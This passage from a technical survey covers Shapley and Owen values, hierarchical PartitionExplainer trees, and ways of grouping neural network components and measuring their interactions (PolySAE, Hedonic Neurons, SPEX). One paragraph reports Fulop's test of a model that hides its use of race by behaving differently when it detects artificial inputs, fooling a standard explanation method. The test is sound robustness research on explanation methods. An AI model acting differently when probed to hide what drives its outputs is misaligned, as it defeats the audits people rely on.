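Putting the largest effects first can also hide components that oppose each other. If one member of a group raises the output by 1 and another lowers it by 1, the group as a whole has no effect and goes to the back of the queue. If the budget runs out before the group's turn, both members get a score of zero. ADAG's groups, whose members mostly push the output in the same direction, would reduce this risk.

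*Partition explainer*, an older SHAP notebook, explains that SHAP uses the method by default for text and images but not for tables. Giving credit to a whole phrase or image patch makes sense, but sharing it among a table's columns may not. By the same reasoning, a researcher can stop at a group of network components to study the group itself, such as a family of SAE features, but not to rank its members.

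A setting called `fixed_context` makes the method much cheaper by testing each group in only one context. This takes about 2*n* runs, even for a chain, but changes the credit. These are the results for the three backups with the tree ((*a*, *b*), *c*):

| Setting | Other components during each test | *a* | *b* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Both off and on | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 0 | Off | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |
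| 1 | On | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

With either of the settings that use less compute, the code also stores the two-switch interaction between the two branches at each split. Setting 0 gives the interaction measured starting from nothing, and setting 1 gives the negative of the interaction in the intact network. A tree of 1,000 components would thus yield 999 interactions between groups for about 2,000 runs per prompt. These interactions are more informative than the final scores, in which the code divides them equally among the members.

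### The promise about correlated features

Masking features one at a time can create unrealistic inputs, such as a district where the houses have many rooms but hardly any bedrooms. A model's output for such an input may be a poor guide to how it treats real ones. According to SHAP's documentation, a group of correlated features gets the total credit it would have had as a single feature.

This works because calculating the group's total only requires switching the whole group on or off. But the guarantee covers only groups that form a branch of the tree, and dividing the credit within a group still requires masking its members separately. The total can also depend on how the tree arranges everything outside the group.

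*Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations* (2021) uses similar group values to reconcile two ways of filling in masked features, with and without accounting for their correlation with the remaining features. If the groups are independent of each other, both methods fill in a whole group the same way, so the group's total credit is the same under both.

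Fulop tested whether avoiding unrealistic inputs makes explanations harder to fool, using a model that predicts from a defendant's race but hides this by behaving differently when it detects artificial inputs. The model fooled a standard method for estimating Shapley values. PartitionExplainer revealed the influence of race, but also gave large scores to some irrelevant features. A tree that Fulop designed by hand gave those features less credit. Fulop cautions that the test covered only one kind of attack.

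### Running it on a network's components

PartitionExplainer was built for inputs, but a researcher can adapt it to internal components by supplying three things:

| What SHAP requires | For an ordinary explanation | For internal components |
|---|---|---|
| A model function | Takes rows of features and returns outputs | Takes rows of on/off switches, ablates the components that are off, and returns *v* |
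| A masker | Replaces hidden features with background values | Turns off the switches for hidden components |
| A tree, in the format of the SciPy library | Comes from correlations between features | Comes from co-activation, attribution profiles or another similarity |

The prompt stays fixed inside the model function. The researcher has to choose the ablation method and repeat the calculation over many prompts. To use SHAP's own tree builder, the researcher can give it a table of activations with one row per token and one column per component.

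The tree can also set the smallest groups that the method tests. Fulop explains that giving a merge a negative distance stops the method from splitting that group. This requires fewer runs, but each member then receives an equal share of the group's credit.

### When the tree makes no difference

How a tree changes credit depends on the dividends, the portions of the output that belong to exact sets of components. Shapley and Owen values are additive, so we can divide each dividend separately and add up the results.

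A set's dividend appears only when its last member switches on, and that member gets all of it. In a random order, each of the set's members is equally likely to be last. The Shapley value therefore divides the dividend equally:

Shapley share = *m*(*T*) / (number of components in *T*)

In the orders that the Owen value allows, each group that *T* touches is equally likely to come last. Within that group, each of *T*'s members is equally likely to be the last one. The Owen value therefore divides the dividend equally among groups, and then equally within each group:

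Owen share of *i* = *m*(*T*) / (number of groups *T* touches × number of *T*'s members in *i*'s group)

The three backups have a dividend of 1 for each component, −1 for each pair and 1 for all three together. With the groups {*a*, *b*} and {*c*}, this gives:

Shapley(*c*) = 1 − 1/2 − 1/2 + 1/3 = 1/3

Owen(*c*) = 1 − 1/2 − 1/2 + 1/2 = 1/2

Owen(*a*) = 1 − 1/2 − 1/2 + 1/4 = 1/4

The Shapley and Owen values differ only in the last term. Both split a pair's dividend in half, whether its members share a group (1 × 2) or belong to different groups (2 × 1). They therefore agree whenever no interaction involves more than two components. SHAP's documentation mentions this agreement only for linear models, which have no interactions.

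The same rule applies at every level of a tree, so Winter values also agree with Shapley values if all interactions are between pairs. But a binary tree can't divide a triple's dividend equally, because it must separate one component from the other two at some point, which gives shares of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. SHAP's newer CoalitionExplainer allows three or more branches at a split, so it can give each of three backups 1/3. The computation needed for a split with *K* branches grows as 2<sup>*K*</sup>.

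Fulop found that the tree's scores were close to the exact Shapley values for most of the California house prices. This may be because the model has only weak interactions among three or more features. The explanation in the California notebook is less likely. It is that the method tests each feature with all the others masked and with none masked, and that these two effects bound the feature's credit. The credit can fall outside those bounds. For example, if the output is 1 when at least two of three components are on and 0 otherwise, switching on *x* has no effect when the other two are both off or both on, yet its Shapley value is 1/3.

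The same may be true of some behaviours in language models, such as those for which Ma and colleagues found nearly additive effects. Redundancy among many components is different, because if any one of six components is enough to produce a behaviour, all 63 non-empty sets of them have a dividend of 1 or −1, including 42 sets of three or more. The six "an" neurons in Llama come close to this pattern, so a tree could substantially change their scores.

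### How splitting one group affects another

Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful Group Shapley Value*, studied how a group's credit depends on the other groups. Their components are pieces of training data, and *v* is the performance of a model trained on them. The usual *group Shapley value* treats each group as a single participant. When they kept one group fixed and divided the rest of the data into more and more groups, the fixed group's value fell, even though the data was the same. They call splitting data this way a "shell company attack", because a data seller could earn more by dividing its data among several companies.

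The three backups show the same effect. When *a* and *b* are grouped, the group and *c* each get 1/2 of the credit. When *a* and *b* are separate, they get 2/3 between them, and *c* gets 1/3.

Lee and colleagues prove when to expect this for data drawn at random from a single source. Let *U*(*s*) be the expected performance with *s* pieces of data. Splitting a group raises the expected total of its parts if

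*U*(*s* + 3) − 3*U*(*s* + 2) + 3*U*(*s* + 1) − *U*(*s*) > 0

This expression is the *third difference* of *U*. It is positive when returns diminish more and more slowly. For example, if three successive pieces of data add 16, 8 and 4 points of accuracy, the third difference is 4 − 2 × 8 + 16 = 4. Lee and colleagues note that performance often levels off in this way.

For three interchangeable components and *s* = 0, the third difference is exactly the dividend of all three together. Our rule for dividing dividends then gives the effect of grouping *a* with *b*. Component *c* gets half of that dividend instead of a third, so its credit changes by a sixth of the dividend:

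| Output is 1 if | Dividend of all three | Credit for *c*, with *a* and *b* separate | Credit for *c*, with {*a*, *b*} as a group |
|---|---|---|---|
| at least one is on | +1 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| all three are on | +1 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| at least two are on | −2 | 1/3 | 0 |

Splitting {*a*, *b*} therefore lowers *c*'s credit in the first two cases and raises it in the third. The direction depends on the sign of the three-way dividend, not simply on whether the components are redundant or synergistic.

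To prevent such changes, Lee and colleagues require that a group's value stay the same however the other components are grouped, a condition they call *faithfulness*. Many scoring rules satisfy it, including one that scores groups only by their size. But the researchers prove that only one rule also satisfies group versions of Shapley's four standard conditions. That rule scores each group by adding up its members' individual Shapley values. It gives {*a*, *b*} 2/3 and *c* 1/3 under any grouping.

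Whether the usual group value is unfair depends on the question being asked. Naudot and colleagues treat it as a measure of what a group contributes as an inseparable unit, so the scores need not match after a rival group is split. The number of heads that carry out each function may be irrelevant to a researcher comparing what two whole functions contribute.

The usual group value is also less affected by feature splitting. Suppose either *a* or *b* alone is enough to do a job, so each gets 1/2. A larger SAE then splits *b* into two features, either of which can do the whole job. The individual Shapley values are now 1/3 each, so the faithful value of *b*'s two parts is 2/3. The usual group value treats the two parts as one unit, so *a* and *b* still get 1/2 each. Faithful values don't change when the same components are regrouped, but they can change when a component is split into smaller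 ones.

The faithful value also takes a lot of computation, because calculating it exactly requires the individual Shapley values, which depend on all 2<sup>*n*</sup> subsets of components. If a group contains a fixed share of the components, the number of runs needed to estimate the individual values and add them up grows roughly with *n*². Lee and colleagues' faster method reduces this to roughly *n*, apart from logarithmic factors. It starts by giving the group credit in proportion to its size, then adjusts that credit according to whether subsets with more of the group's members perform better than other subsets of the same size.

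The guarantee for the faster method assumes that removing one component from a large set has little effect. That assumption is reasonable for one example among thousands in a training set, but less so for a network, where a behaviour can depend heavily on a single component, as with Llama's text-copying neurons. The method might still work well on networks, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

### What changing the tree did on images

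SHAP's default tree for images ignores their content and keeps cutting rectangles in half. Rashid and colleagues replaced it with a tree that starts from single pixels and merges neighbouring regions. Their method, ShapBPT, first merges the regions with the lowest score on

(squared colour range) × (area) × √(perimeter)

where each quantity describes the merged region. This favours small, compact regions of similar colour. Both trees use the same rule for dividing credit, so the comparison isolates the choice of tree better than most.

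Across seven experiments with different models and image collections, ShapBPT generally did better than SHAP's tree. The measures included how well the highest-scoring pixels matched an outline of the object and how the model's output changed as the researchers added or removed those pixels. One exception was a test on a standard image classifier, where SHAP's tree did slightly better when the researchers added pixels but worse when they removed them.

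Rashid and colleagues also asked 20 graduate students to rank explanations from four methods for four images each:

| Method | Ranked first | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| ShapBPT | 51% | 1.79 |
| GradCAM, which uses gradients | 33% | 2.41 |
| LIME, which uses fixed image segments | 10% | 2.56 |
| SHAP's rectangular tree | 6% | 3.24 |

The difference between ShapBPT and SHAP's tree was statistically significant, while the differences from the other two methods were marginal. Participants said they liked the clear, crisp look of ShapBPT's explanations. This preference is a reason to use ShapBPT for presentation, but it doesn't show that ShapBPT assigns credit more accurately.

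Rashid and colleagues tested variants of the formula on 100 images, with 100 runs each, to see which parts mattered. Ignoring colour reduced the best overlap with the object's outline by 24.4%, and the average overlap across thresholds by 12.6%. Ignoring the perimeter reduced them by only 3.8% and 2.7%. But measuring overlap with an outline favours a tree that follows colour boundaries, because objects often have such boundaries whether or not the model uses them.

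An experiment that replaced the neural network with a linear function measuring how much of the object is visible helps explain the improvement. For a linear function, every tree gives the same scores if the method runs to the end, so any difference must come from stopping early. ShapBPT still did better than SHAP's tree at every budget tested. Its tree reaches the object's outline in fewer splits, so less credit remains on regions that mix object and background. Much of its advantage on real models could have the same cause, in which case the better tree mainly produces similar scores faster. Rashid and colleagues likewise describe it as an accelerator.

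*Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* (Zhou, Xiao and Weng, 2026) builds the tree using the model's responses. It first divides the image along visible edges. It then shows the model each region with the rest of the image masked, and merges neighbouring regions that produce similar scores. Merging regions by score is closer to clustering components by causal effect than by activity.

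On a collection of images with outlined objects, the results were mixed:

| Measure | SHAP | h-SHAP, another tree method | O-Shap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the object | 0.278 | 0.225 | 0.338 |
| Match with a box around the object | 0.615 | 0.494 | 0.471 |
| Concentration of credit on the object | 0.566 | 0.478 | 0.569 |
| Seconds per image | 3.65 | 0.48 | 2.52 |

These methods differ in more than their trees, so the table doesn't show how much the tree contributed. Zhou and colleagues compared O-Shap's tree with SHAP's rectangles and with a tree based on colour and position, but they showed heatmaps for only a few images and gave no scores.

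The paper argues that a good tree should be consistent, meaning that if the model recognises an object in a small region, it should also recognise it in the larger region that contains it. It offers a proof that its merging rule ensures this, but the proof assumes that a merged region's score is about the average of its parts' scores. Interactions can make that assumption false.

The merging rule also handles synergy poorly. If the model relies on two parts of an object appearing together, each part scores close to zero by itself, just like an irrelevant piece of background. The rule may then merge one part with the background before it merges the two parts with each other. Grouping network components by the effect of switching each one on alone would cause the same problem for the inputs to an AND gate.

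## Do components that fire together also interact?

Clustering components by activity before measuring interactions assumes that the components' activity is a guide to how they interact. Deng and colleagues, for example, formed their concept groups entirely from co-activation. The assumption can fail because components may always be active together without interacting, or may interact strongly without ever being active together.

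### Counterexamples in both directions

Suppose components *a* and *b* are active on exactly the same tokens, and each adds 1 to the output. Their correlation is 1, so a clustering algorithm merges them, but their interaction is zero because their combined effect is just the sum of their separate effects.

Pairs that fire together without interacting are probably common, because a transformer's components add their outputs to a shared running total. Two components interact only if one affects the other or if something later in the model responds nonlinearly to their sum. For example, the SAE features that Ma and colleagues ablated were selected to be active together, yet their combined effect was often close to the sum of their separate effects.

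If *b* is a backup that becomes active only when *a* is missing, the two are never active together, but their interaction is −1, as for an OR gate. Recording activity in the intact network can't reveal this interaction, because *b* would look the same if it never did anything. But fully dormant backups may be rare, since most of the compensating components that Ahmad and colleagues found were already active before the ablation.

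| Pair | Active together | Interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Each adds 1 to the output | Always | 0 |
| Both needed | Always | +1 |
| Either is enough, both active | Always | −1 |
| One is a dormant backup for the other | Never | −1 |
| Features for Monday and Tuesday | Never | 0 |

Co-activation is still useful for ruling pairs out. If an SAE feature is inactive on a prompt, and stays inactive when another feature is removed, setting it to zero changes nothing, so the interaction between the two is exactly zero. Two features can therefore interact only on prompts where both are active, unless one is a backup that activates when the other is removed. They can be active on different tokens. For example, a feature active on "Dallas" can interact with one active at the end of the sentence. This rule eliminates most pairs of rare features, but it doesn't show which of the remaining pairs interact,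 or with what sign. It also fails if the researcher replaces activations with their averages instead of zero, because that makes inactive features slightly active.

### Interaction terms in an SAE's decoder

Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, added terms for pairs and triples of features to the sum that an SAE uses to reconstruct an activation:

reconstruction = *b* + Σ *z*<sub>i</sub> *d*<sub>i</sub> + *λ*<sub>2</sub> Σ *z*<sub>i</sub> *z*<sub>j</sub> *d*<sub>ij</sub> + *λ*<sub>3</sub> Σ *z*<sub>i</sub> *z*<sub>j</sub> *z*<sub>k</sub> *d*<sub>ijk</sub>

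Here *b* is a constant, *z*<sub>i</sub> is the strength of feature *i* and *d*<sub>i</sub> is its direction. The direction *d*<sub>ij</sub> contributes only when features *i* and *j* are both active, and training sets the weights *λ*<sub>2</sub> and *λ*<sub>3</sub>. In one example, a feature for "star" and a feature for "coffee" combine to represent Starbucks, which adding the two features would not capture.

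With 16,384 features, there are too many pairs to learn a separate direction for each. PolySAE instead learns a short list of numbers *u*<sub>i</sub> (64, for example) for each feature. It multiplies two features' lists entry by entry, then uses a shared matrix to convert the result into the pair's direction. In GPT-2 small, this adds only about 3% to the SAE's parameters.

The researchers then asked whether the pair terms merely track co-activation. They measured each term's strength from the decoder's weights and counted how often its two features were active on the same token in a million web texts. The correlation between strength and count was 0.06. For an ordinary SAE, the covariance of the features' activations had a correlation of 0.82 with the same kind of count.

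The 0.82 is unsurprising because covariance largely measures how often two features are active together. The 0.06 is more informative, but it may understate the relationship. Only 64 features are active on any token, so each token activates only 2,016 of the 134 million pairs. Many pairs must therefore rarely or never be active together, and training barely constrains their terms. The strength of such a term is a by-product of how training shaped each feature in other pairs. Including many of these pairs in the calculation would pull the correlation towards zero.

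More importantly, the pair terms describe how features interact in reconstructing activations, not in producing the model's output. Two features could have a strong pair term even if their effects on the output simply add up. They could also have no pair term and still act as the inputs to an OR gate in a later layer. To find out whether two features interact in producing the output, a researcher has to ablate both and measure the output.

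Koromilas and colleagues tested how their features affect GPT-2's output by adding pairs of directions to its activations. For example, adding the directions for "Canada" and "oil" made GPT-2 name the Keystone XL pipeline. PolySAE's directions promoted the intended word more than an ordinary SAE's did for 21 of 27 concepts. But the researchers added *d*<sub>i</sub> + *d*<sub>j</sub> without the pair term, so the test shows that the individual directions are useful but doesn't show whether the interaction is.

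The pair terms also didn't make the reconstructions more accurate overall. Across 12 comparisons, the reconstruction error rose in seven and fell in three, and the reconstructions preserved the model's predictions about equally well with or without them. The pair terms may still be real, because an ordinary SAE can capture the same information by devoting a separate feature to Starbucks. But these results provide no evidence that the terms capture something the output depends on and ordinary SAEs miss.

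### Hedonic Neurons: grouping by interaction

Chowdhury and colleagues compared groups of neurons based on interaction scores with groups based on activity. They fine-tuned the MLPs in layers 7 to 14 of three language models (LLaMA-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B) on pairs of search queries and documents. The three tasks were to predict what share of the query's words the document contains, to predict how often those words appear relative to the document's length, and to rank documents by relevance. The researchers ablated a neuron by resetting its weights to their values before fine-tuning, which removes only what it learned for the task.

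They tried two scores for pairs of neurons in the same layer. *Orthogonal co-activation* requires no ablation:

score(*i*, *j*) = (1 − |cosine similarity of output directions|) × correlation of activations

It is high for neurons that are active together but write in different directions. The researchers based *pairwise ablation synergy* on the two-switch formula, which they estimated from gradients instead of removing each pair.

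To turn scores into groups, they used an algorithm from the theory of hedonic games, in which players care only about who else is in their group. A neuron's preference for a group is its average score with its three best partners there. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Draw 800,000 candidate groups of 2 to 10 neurons and keep 80,000 for the round.
2. For each neuron, find the best candidate group that contains it, and draw arrows from the neuron to its three best partners in that group.
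3. Find a set of neurons that can all reach each other along the arrows, with no arrow leaving the set. Make it a group and remove its members.
4. Repeat until every neuron has a group.

The aim is a stable partition. With the settings used, there should be at least a 90% chance that at most 10% of randomly drawn groups would suit every member better than its current group does.

The comparison included k-means, Ward clustering and random groups with the same sizes as the hedonic groups. Here are some of the results:

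| Groups | LLaMA: loss on word coverage | LLaMA: loss on ranking | Predictive *R*², word coverage | Predictive *R*², ranking | LLaMA: pair score, word coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| K-means | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.21 | −0.23 |
| Ward | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.21 | −0.11 |
| Orthogonal co-activation | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.08 |
| Ablation synergy | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.12 |

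The loss is the drop in performance on new data after ablating one group. The predictive *R*² is the share of variation in the target that a linear model explains using each group's average activation, averaged over the three language models. Across all three tasks, it was 0.42 to 0.47 for ablation synergy, compared with 0.15 to 0.21 for k-means and Ward. The pair score is the average interaction within groups. The ablation-synergy groups lead on this measure partly because the algorithm chose them for high pair scores.

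Orthogonal co-activation did much better than k-means and Ward, although it also relies on correlated activity. This suggests co-activation is a better guide when combined with a difference in output direction. But the methods also differ in how they form groups, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of output direction.

The ranking losses are more informative than those for word coverage. The share of words covered lies between 0 and 1, so always guessing 0.5 would give a mean squared error of at most 0.25. After fine-tuning, LLaMA's error was 0.52 and Mistral's was 10.94. Unless the researchers rescaled the target, neither model had learned the task, and a further loss of 0.11 is hard to interpret. On ranking, by contrast, fine-tuning raised LLaMA's score from 0.18 to 0.75.

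Even there, a loss of 0.14 would be surprisingly large for removing a typical group, since each layer has about 500 groups and undoing all the fine-tuning would cause a loss of only about 0.57. The 0.14 figure may come from the most important groups, but the paper doesn't specify whether it does.

### Partners or backups?

The pair score in Chowdhury and colleagues' September 2025 preprint is the two-switch formula with a minus sign in front, so an OR pair scores +1 and an AND pair −1. They describe a positive score as synergy, but if the method uses the formula as written, it looks for neurons that can substitute for each other.

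The preprint's appendix uses the opposite sign to score the finished groups. Chowdhury and colleagues adopted that sign throughout the version published at the ICLR conference in 2026, but the verbal descriptions still conflict:

| Version and use | AND pair | OR pair | Description of a positive score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint, forming groups | −1 | +1 | The neurons produce something neither could alone |
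| Preprint, scoring groups | +1 | −1 | Removing both does more harm than the separate removals added up |
| Published version, both uses | +1 | −1 | Both descriptions |

Removing both components of an OR pair does more harm than the sum of the harms from removing each alone, while removing both components of an AND pair does less. The second description therefore fits backups, even where the formula gives them a negative score.

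The results are the same in both versions. If the researchers had formed groups with one sign and scored them with the other, the ablation-synergy groups should have had negative scores, but they had the highest scores. The code therefore probably used the same sign for both, though it is unclear from the papers which one. K-means groups neurons with similar activity, which are more likely to be redundant than to depend on each other, and its groups scored well below zero. That fits the published sign, with AND positive, but it is weak evidence because it assumes part of what the study was meant to test.

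The sign affects the conclusion that the method finds cooperating neurons rather than backups, but not the measured losses or the predictive *R*².

A more basic problem concerns the output that the score uses. To find groups where they form, the researchers did not use the model's final output. They applied a copy of the final task head directly to the running total after the neurons' own layer:

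score after layer = *w* · (running total before the MLP + sum of the neurons' outputs) + constant

This is a sum with a separate term for each neuron, so removing two neurons from the same layer changes it by the sum of their separate effects, and every interaction is zero. The second derivatives that the researchers used as an approximation are also zero. The reported scores are not zero, so the code presumably includes a step that the formula leaves out. It may rescale the running total first, as these models do before their final output. In that case, the scores would reflect interactions through the rescaling but would still leave out any AND or OR gates in later layers.

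This makes the pair scores poor evidence about whether co-active neurons interact. In the language models, k-means groups scored further from zero than random groups, which suggests that co-activation carries some information about interaction. The published version adds an experiment on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The pattern differs there, with k-means and Ward groups scoring 0.018 and 0.021, slightly above the 0.010 for random groups. Removing the ablation-synergy groups again caused the largest loss, 0.91 percentage points of accuracy compared with 0.33 for Ward. There is reasonable evidence that the method finds important groups, but not that their members interact in the way the paper describes.

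### Grouping by interaction without measuring every pair

If activity is an unreliable guide to which components interact, the natural alternative is to group them by interaction. But that is circular if researchers must first measure every pair. One MLP layer of LLaMA-3.1-8B has 14,336 neurons and about 103 million pairs.

Second derivatives make each pair cheaper to score:

interaction(*i*, *j*) ≈ *a*<sub>i</sub> *a*<sub>j</sub> × ∂²*v*/∂*a*<sub>i</sub>∂*a*<sub>j</sub>

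Here *a*<sub>i</sub> and *a*<sub>j</sub> are the activations that the ablation would set to zero. Differentiating one component's gradient again gives its second derivatives with all the other components at once. For 1,000 components, this takes about 1,000 calculations per prompt, compared with 499,500 joint ablations to test every pair.

The approximation describes only small changes around the current activations, so it can fail for a full ablation. With *x* and *y* both equal to 1, it gives:

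| Output | Actual interaction | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| *xy* (AND) | +1 | +1 |
| *x* + *y* − *xy* (OR) | −1 | −1 |
| 1 − ReLU(1 − *x* − *y*) (OR) | −1 | 0 |

The estimate is also zero for a dormant backup, whose activation is zero, so it misses such backups just as co-activation does. The measure in the preprint by Chowdhury and colleagues has the same limitation because it multiplies the second derivative by the average product of the two activations, which favours neurons that are active together.

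Researchers can also measure a random sample of pairs, which could show whether co-activation predicts interaction in a given model. Ablating 1,000 pairs, chosen to cover a range of co-activation, takes at most 3,001 runs per prompt. If co-activation and interaction turned out to be unrelated, there would be little reason to cluster by activity. Sampling is a poor way to find the few strongest interactions, however, since a sample of 1% of pairs has a 1% chance of including any particular one.

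Sivill and Flach's search for groups whose effects add up also avoids testing every pair. The number of tests grows with *n* log *n*, so 1,000 components would need roughly 10,000 tests. Unlike methods that group correlated inputs, the search can distinguish dependence in the data from interaction in the model. In one of their examples, the model's output is *x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>3</sub>, and *x*<sub>2</sub> always equals *x*<sub>3</sub>. Correlation clustering would merge *x*<sub>2</sub> with *x*<sub>3</sub>, although the model doesn't use *x*<sub>2</sub>. The search keeps *x*<sub>2</sub> and *x*<sub>3</sub> apart if it changes each input independently, but groups them if it fills in missing inputs according to their correlations. Ablating a network's components is closer to changing inputs independently.

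The method found every group correctly in three invented functions of seven inputs, but its other tests used only small tables of data. One problem with applying it to a language model is that it groups together any components connected by a chain of interactions. If most components interact slightly with some others, nearly all of them could end up in one group. Ignoring interactions below a threshold helps, but Sivill and Flach found that the groups could vary a lot with the threshold chosen.

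The other problem is that halving the set can lose an interaction. Suppose the output is 1 only if *a*, *b* and *c* are all on, and every test starts with everything off. The method finds that *a* interacts with {*b*, *c*}. It then tests *a* against *b* and *a* against *c*, finds no interaction either time, and leaves *a* on its own. Starting from random settings, as the original method does with its inputs, makes this less likely.

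### Assuming that few interactions matter

Another approach is to assume that only a few interactions are large, without grouping components. PolySAE gives some support for this assumption. Of about 50 million feature pairs examined, only 292,361 had more than negligible strength, though this again applies only to reconstruction.

Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, used this assumption to find interactions among up to about 1,000 inputs to a language model, such as the words of a review. They write the output as a sum with one term for every set *T* of inputs:

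*v*(*S*) = Σ *F*(*T*) × (−1)<sup>|*S* ∩ *T*|</sup>

Here *S* is the set of inputs left unmasked, and |*S* ∩ *T*| is the number of them that are also in *T*. When *T* is a pair, *F* is a quarter of the two-switch interaction, averaged over all settings of the other inputs. SPEX assumes that most values of *F* are close to zero and that the large ones involve few inputs, usually fewer than five.

The method masks inputs in patterns based on error-correcting codes, which engineers use to recover messages from noisy signals. Each batch of runs divides the terms into 256 groups and gives the total for each group. If few terms are large, many groups contain only one large term. Shifting the masks flips that term's sign or leaves it unchanged, depending on which inputs the term involves, so the pattern of flips identifies those inputs. With 100 inputs, this takes about 20,000 runs, although there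 are 75 million possible sets of five inputs.

Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, reduced the number of runs about tenfold by assuming that a large interaction among several inputs comes with large interactions among subsets of them. When they removed one input at a time from the strongest interactions in two tasks, more than 80% of the resulting smaller sets were also among the strongest. ProxySPEX masks inputs at random, fits a series of small decision trees to the outputs, each correcting the errors of the ones before, and then extracts the interactions from the trees. In two tasks, about 200 terms predicted the model's output as well as the full set did.

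Butler and colleagues also applied ProxySPEX to attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They took three layers at a time, from the beginning, middle and end of the network, and measured accuracy on history questions with different heads set to zero. They used the results to choose which heads to remove. The remaining network answered new questions more accurately than when they chose heads with an additive model or took the best of 5,000 random selections, so interactions help identify which heads can be removed. Interactions accounted for a larger share of the heads' effects in later layers, especially interactions between heads in the same layer.

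For a small number of components, this approach doesn't necessarily save work. The largest budget in the paper's tests on inputs was 8*n* log<sub>2</sub> *n* runs:

| Components | Runs at that budget | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 96 (three layers of heads) | about 5,000 | 4,560 |
| 1,000 | about 80,000 | 499,500 |
| 458,752 (all MLP neurons) | about 69 million | about 105 billion |

With 96 heads, measuring every pair directly takes about as many runs as sampling, though sampling can also detect interactions among more than two heads. With all of Llama's MLP neurons, even the estimated 69 million runs per prompt for sampling are impractical, and that estimate comes from a rule of thumb that the researchers tested on at most 512 inputs. Measuring interactions in the full network therefore still requires grouping or preselecting components.

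The assumptions can also fail. For example, if the output is 1 when at least two of three components are on, the terms for single components and for the triple are equally large, but the terms for pairs are zero. Butler and colleagues confirmed in simulations that their method does worse on functions without the nested pattern.

Redundancy among many components is especially hard to detect. If any one of six components is enough on its own, the terms for all their combinations are equally large, and so are their dividends, so there is no small set of large terms to find. Random masking switches off about half the components in each run, so all six are off in only about one run in 64. The other runs give no sign that the six matter. Putting the six in one group would solve this, because a single switch would remove them all, but we would need to know in advance which six belong together.

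## Should groups match functional roles?

Grouping components that do the same job can produce different groups, depending on what "the same job" means. It can mean that the components respond to the same inputs, have the same effect on the output, or can replace each other.

### Three meanings of "same role"

Consider an invented circuit that helps a model complete "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Without the circuit, the model gives "John" a score of 5 and "Mary" a score of 0. The circuit has three components:

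| Component | Responds to | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | The second "John" | Raises "Mary" by 4 |
| *b* | The second "John" | Lowers "John" by 2 |
| *c* | "Mary" | Raises "Mary" by 2 |

With all three on, "Mary" wins 6 to 3. Removing *a* makes "John" win 3 to 2. "Mary" still wins without *b* (6 to 5) or without *c* (4 to 3), but loses 5 to 4 when both are removed. So *b* and *c* can replace each other, even though they respond to different words and change different scores.

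If *v* is 1 when "Mary" wins and 0 otherwise, the three meanings give these results:

| Meaning | Groups | *v* without the first group | *v* without the second group | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same inputs | {*a*, *b*} and {*c*} | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Same effect | {*a*, *c*} and {*b*} | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Replaceable | {*b*, *c*} and {*a*} | 0 | 0 | +1 |

Only the grouping by replaceability shows that the circuit has two necessary parts. None of the groupings shows that *b* and *c* are backups. Showing that requires putting all three components in separate groups, which gives an interaction of −1 between *b* and *c*. ADAG would keep them separate because it only groups components that have both similar inputs and similar effects.

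Whether components can replace each other also depends on the choice of *v*. If *v* is the lead of "Mary" over "John", each component adds a fixed amount, so every interaction is zero.

### What functional groups are good for

A group with a clear function is easy to name, and ablating it answers a question someone might ask. For example, Shilov and colleagues found nine neurons in nine layers of Llama that help choose between "is" and "are" after "there". Given "Ten cards are put into five envelopes so that there", the intact model gives almost all the probability to "are". Without the nine neurons, it gives "is" a probability of 65%. One could also measure the effect of removing 50 arbitrary neurons, but the result would be hard to interpret.

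Functional groups also keep opposing effects from cancelling, which is why Arora and colleagues count such effects against a grouping.

But a group's name can be too narrow. The group that Shilov and colleagues labelled "multiplication" also supports division and converting kilometres to miles. They describe earlier work on 28 neurons in the same model that perform base-10 addition, both in arithmetic and in questions about months, weekdays and hours. Grouping by human task categories would have split this one function across several groups.

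### What functional groups hide

Functional groups can make redundancy harder to find. Shilov and colleagues describe the six "an" neurons as a kind of redundant voting, but an experiment that only removed all six together would not reveal this.

A partition also gives each component only one role, but some neurons have several. Suppose one neuron's activation is *p* + *q* and another's is *p* − *q*, where *p* and *q* serve different functions. Later layers can recover *p* from the sum of the two activations and *q* from their difference. Zeroing either neuron damages both functions, so no grouping of the neurons separates them. But a researcher can subtract *p* from both activations and leave *q* intact.

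Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, found this pattern in recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time. The networks had learned 11 tasks, including responding in the opposite direction to a stimulus and reporting which of two stimuli is stronger. The researchers looked for a *double dissociation* between these two tasks, in which one ablation impairs only one task and a different ablation impairs only the other. They scored how selective the damage was in networks with two activation functions, softplus and tanh:

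| Units divided between the tasks | Softplus network | Tanh network |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Perpendicular directions | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Directions at other angles allowed | 0.70 | 0.47 |

In the tanh network, even a search for a better assignment of neurons reached a score of only 0.08. The two tasks could be separated only along directions that ran across many neurons. The search was probably imperfect, because the softplus score fell from 0.73 to 0.70 when more angles were allowed, which should never make the best possible division worse.

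Saha and colleagues found similar separations between content and style in image models, and between syntax and meaning in language models. This evidence is less direct, because they tested the separations by checking whether inputs that were close together in each set of directions shared the right property. Their method also needs the two functions specified in advance, so it can't discover unknown ones.

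Grouping SAE features instead of neurons helps with overlap, since a feature is a direction and one neuron can contribute to many features, but each feature still belongs to only one group.

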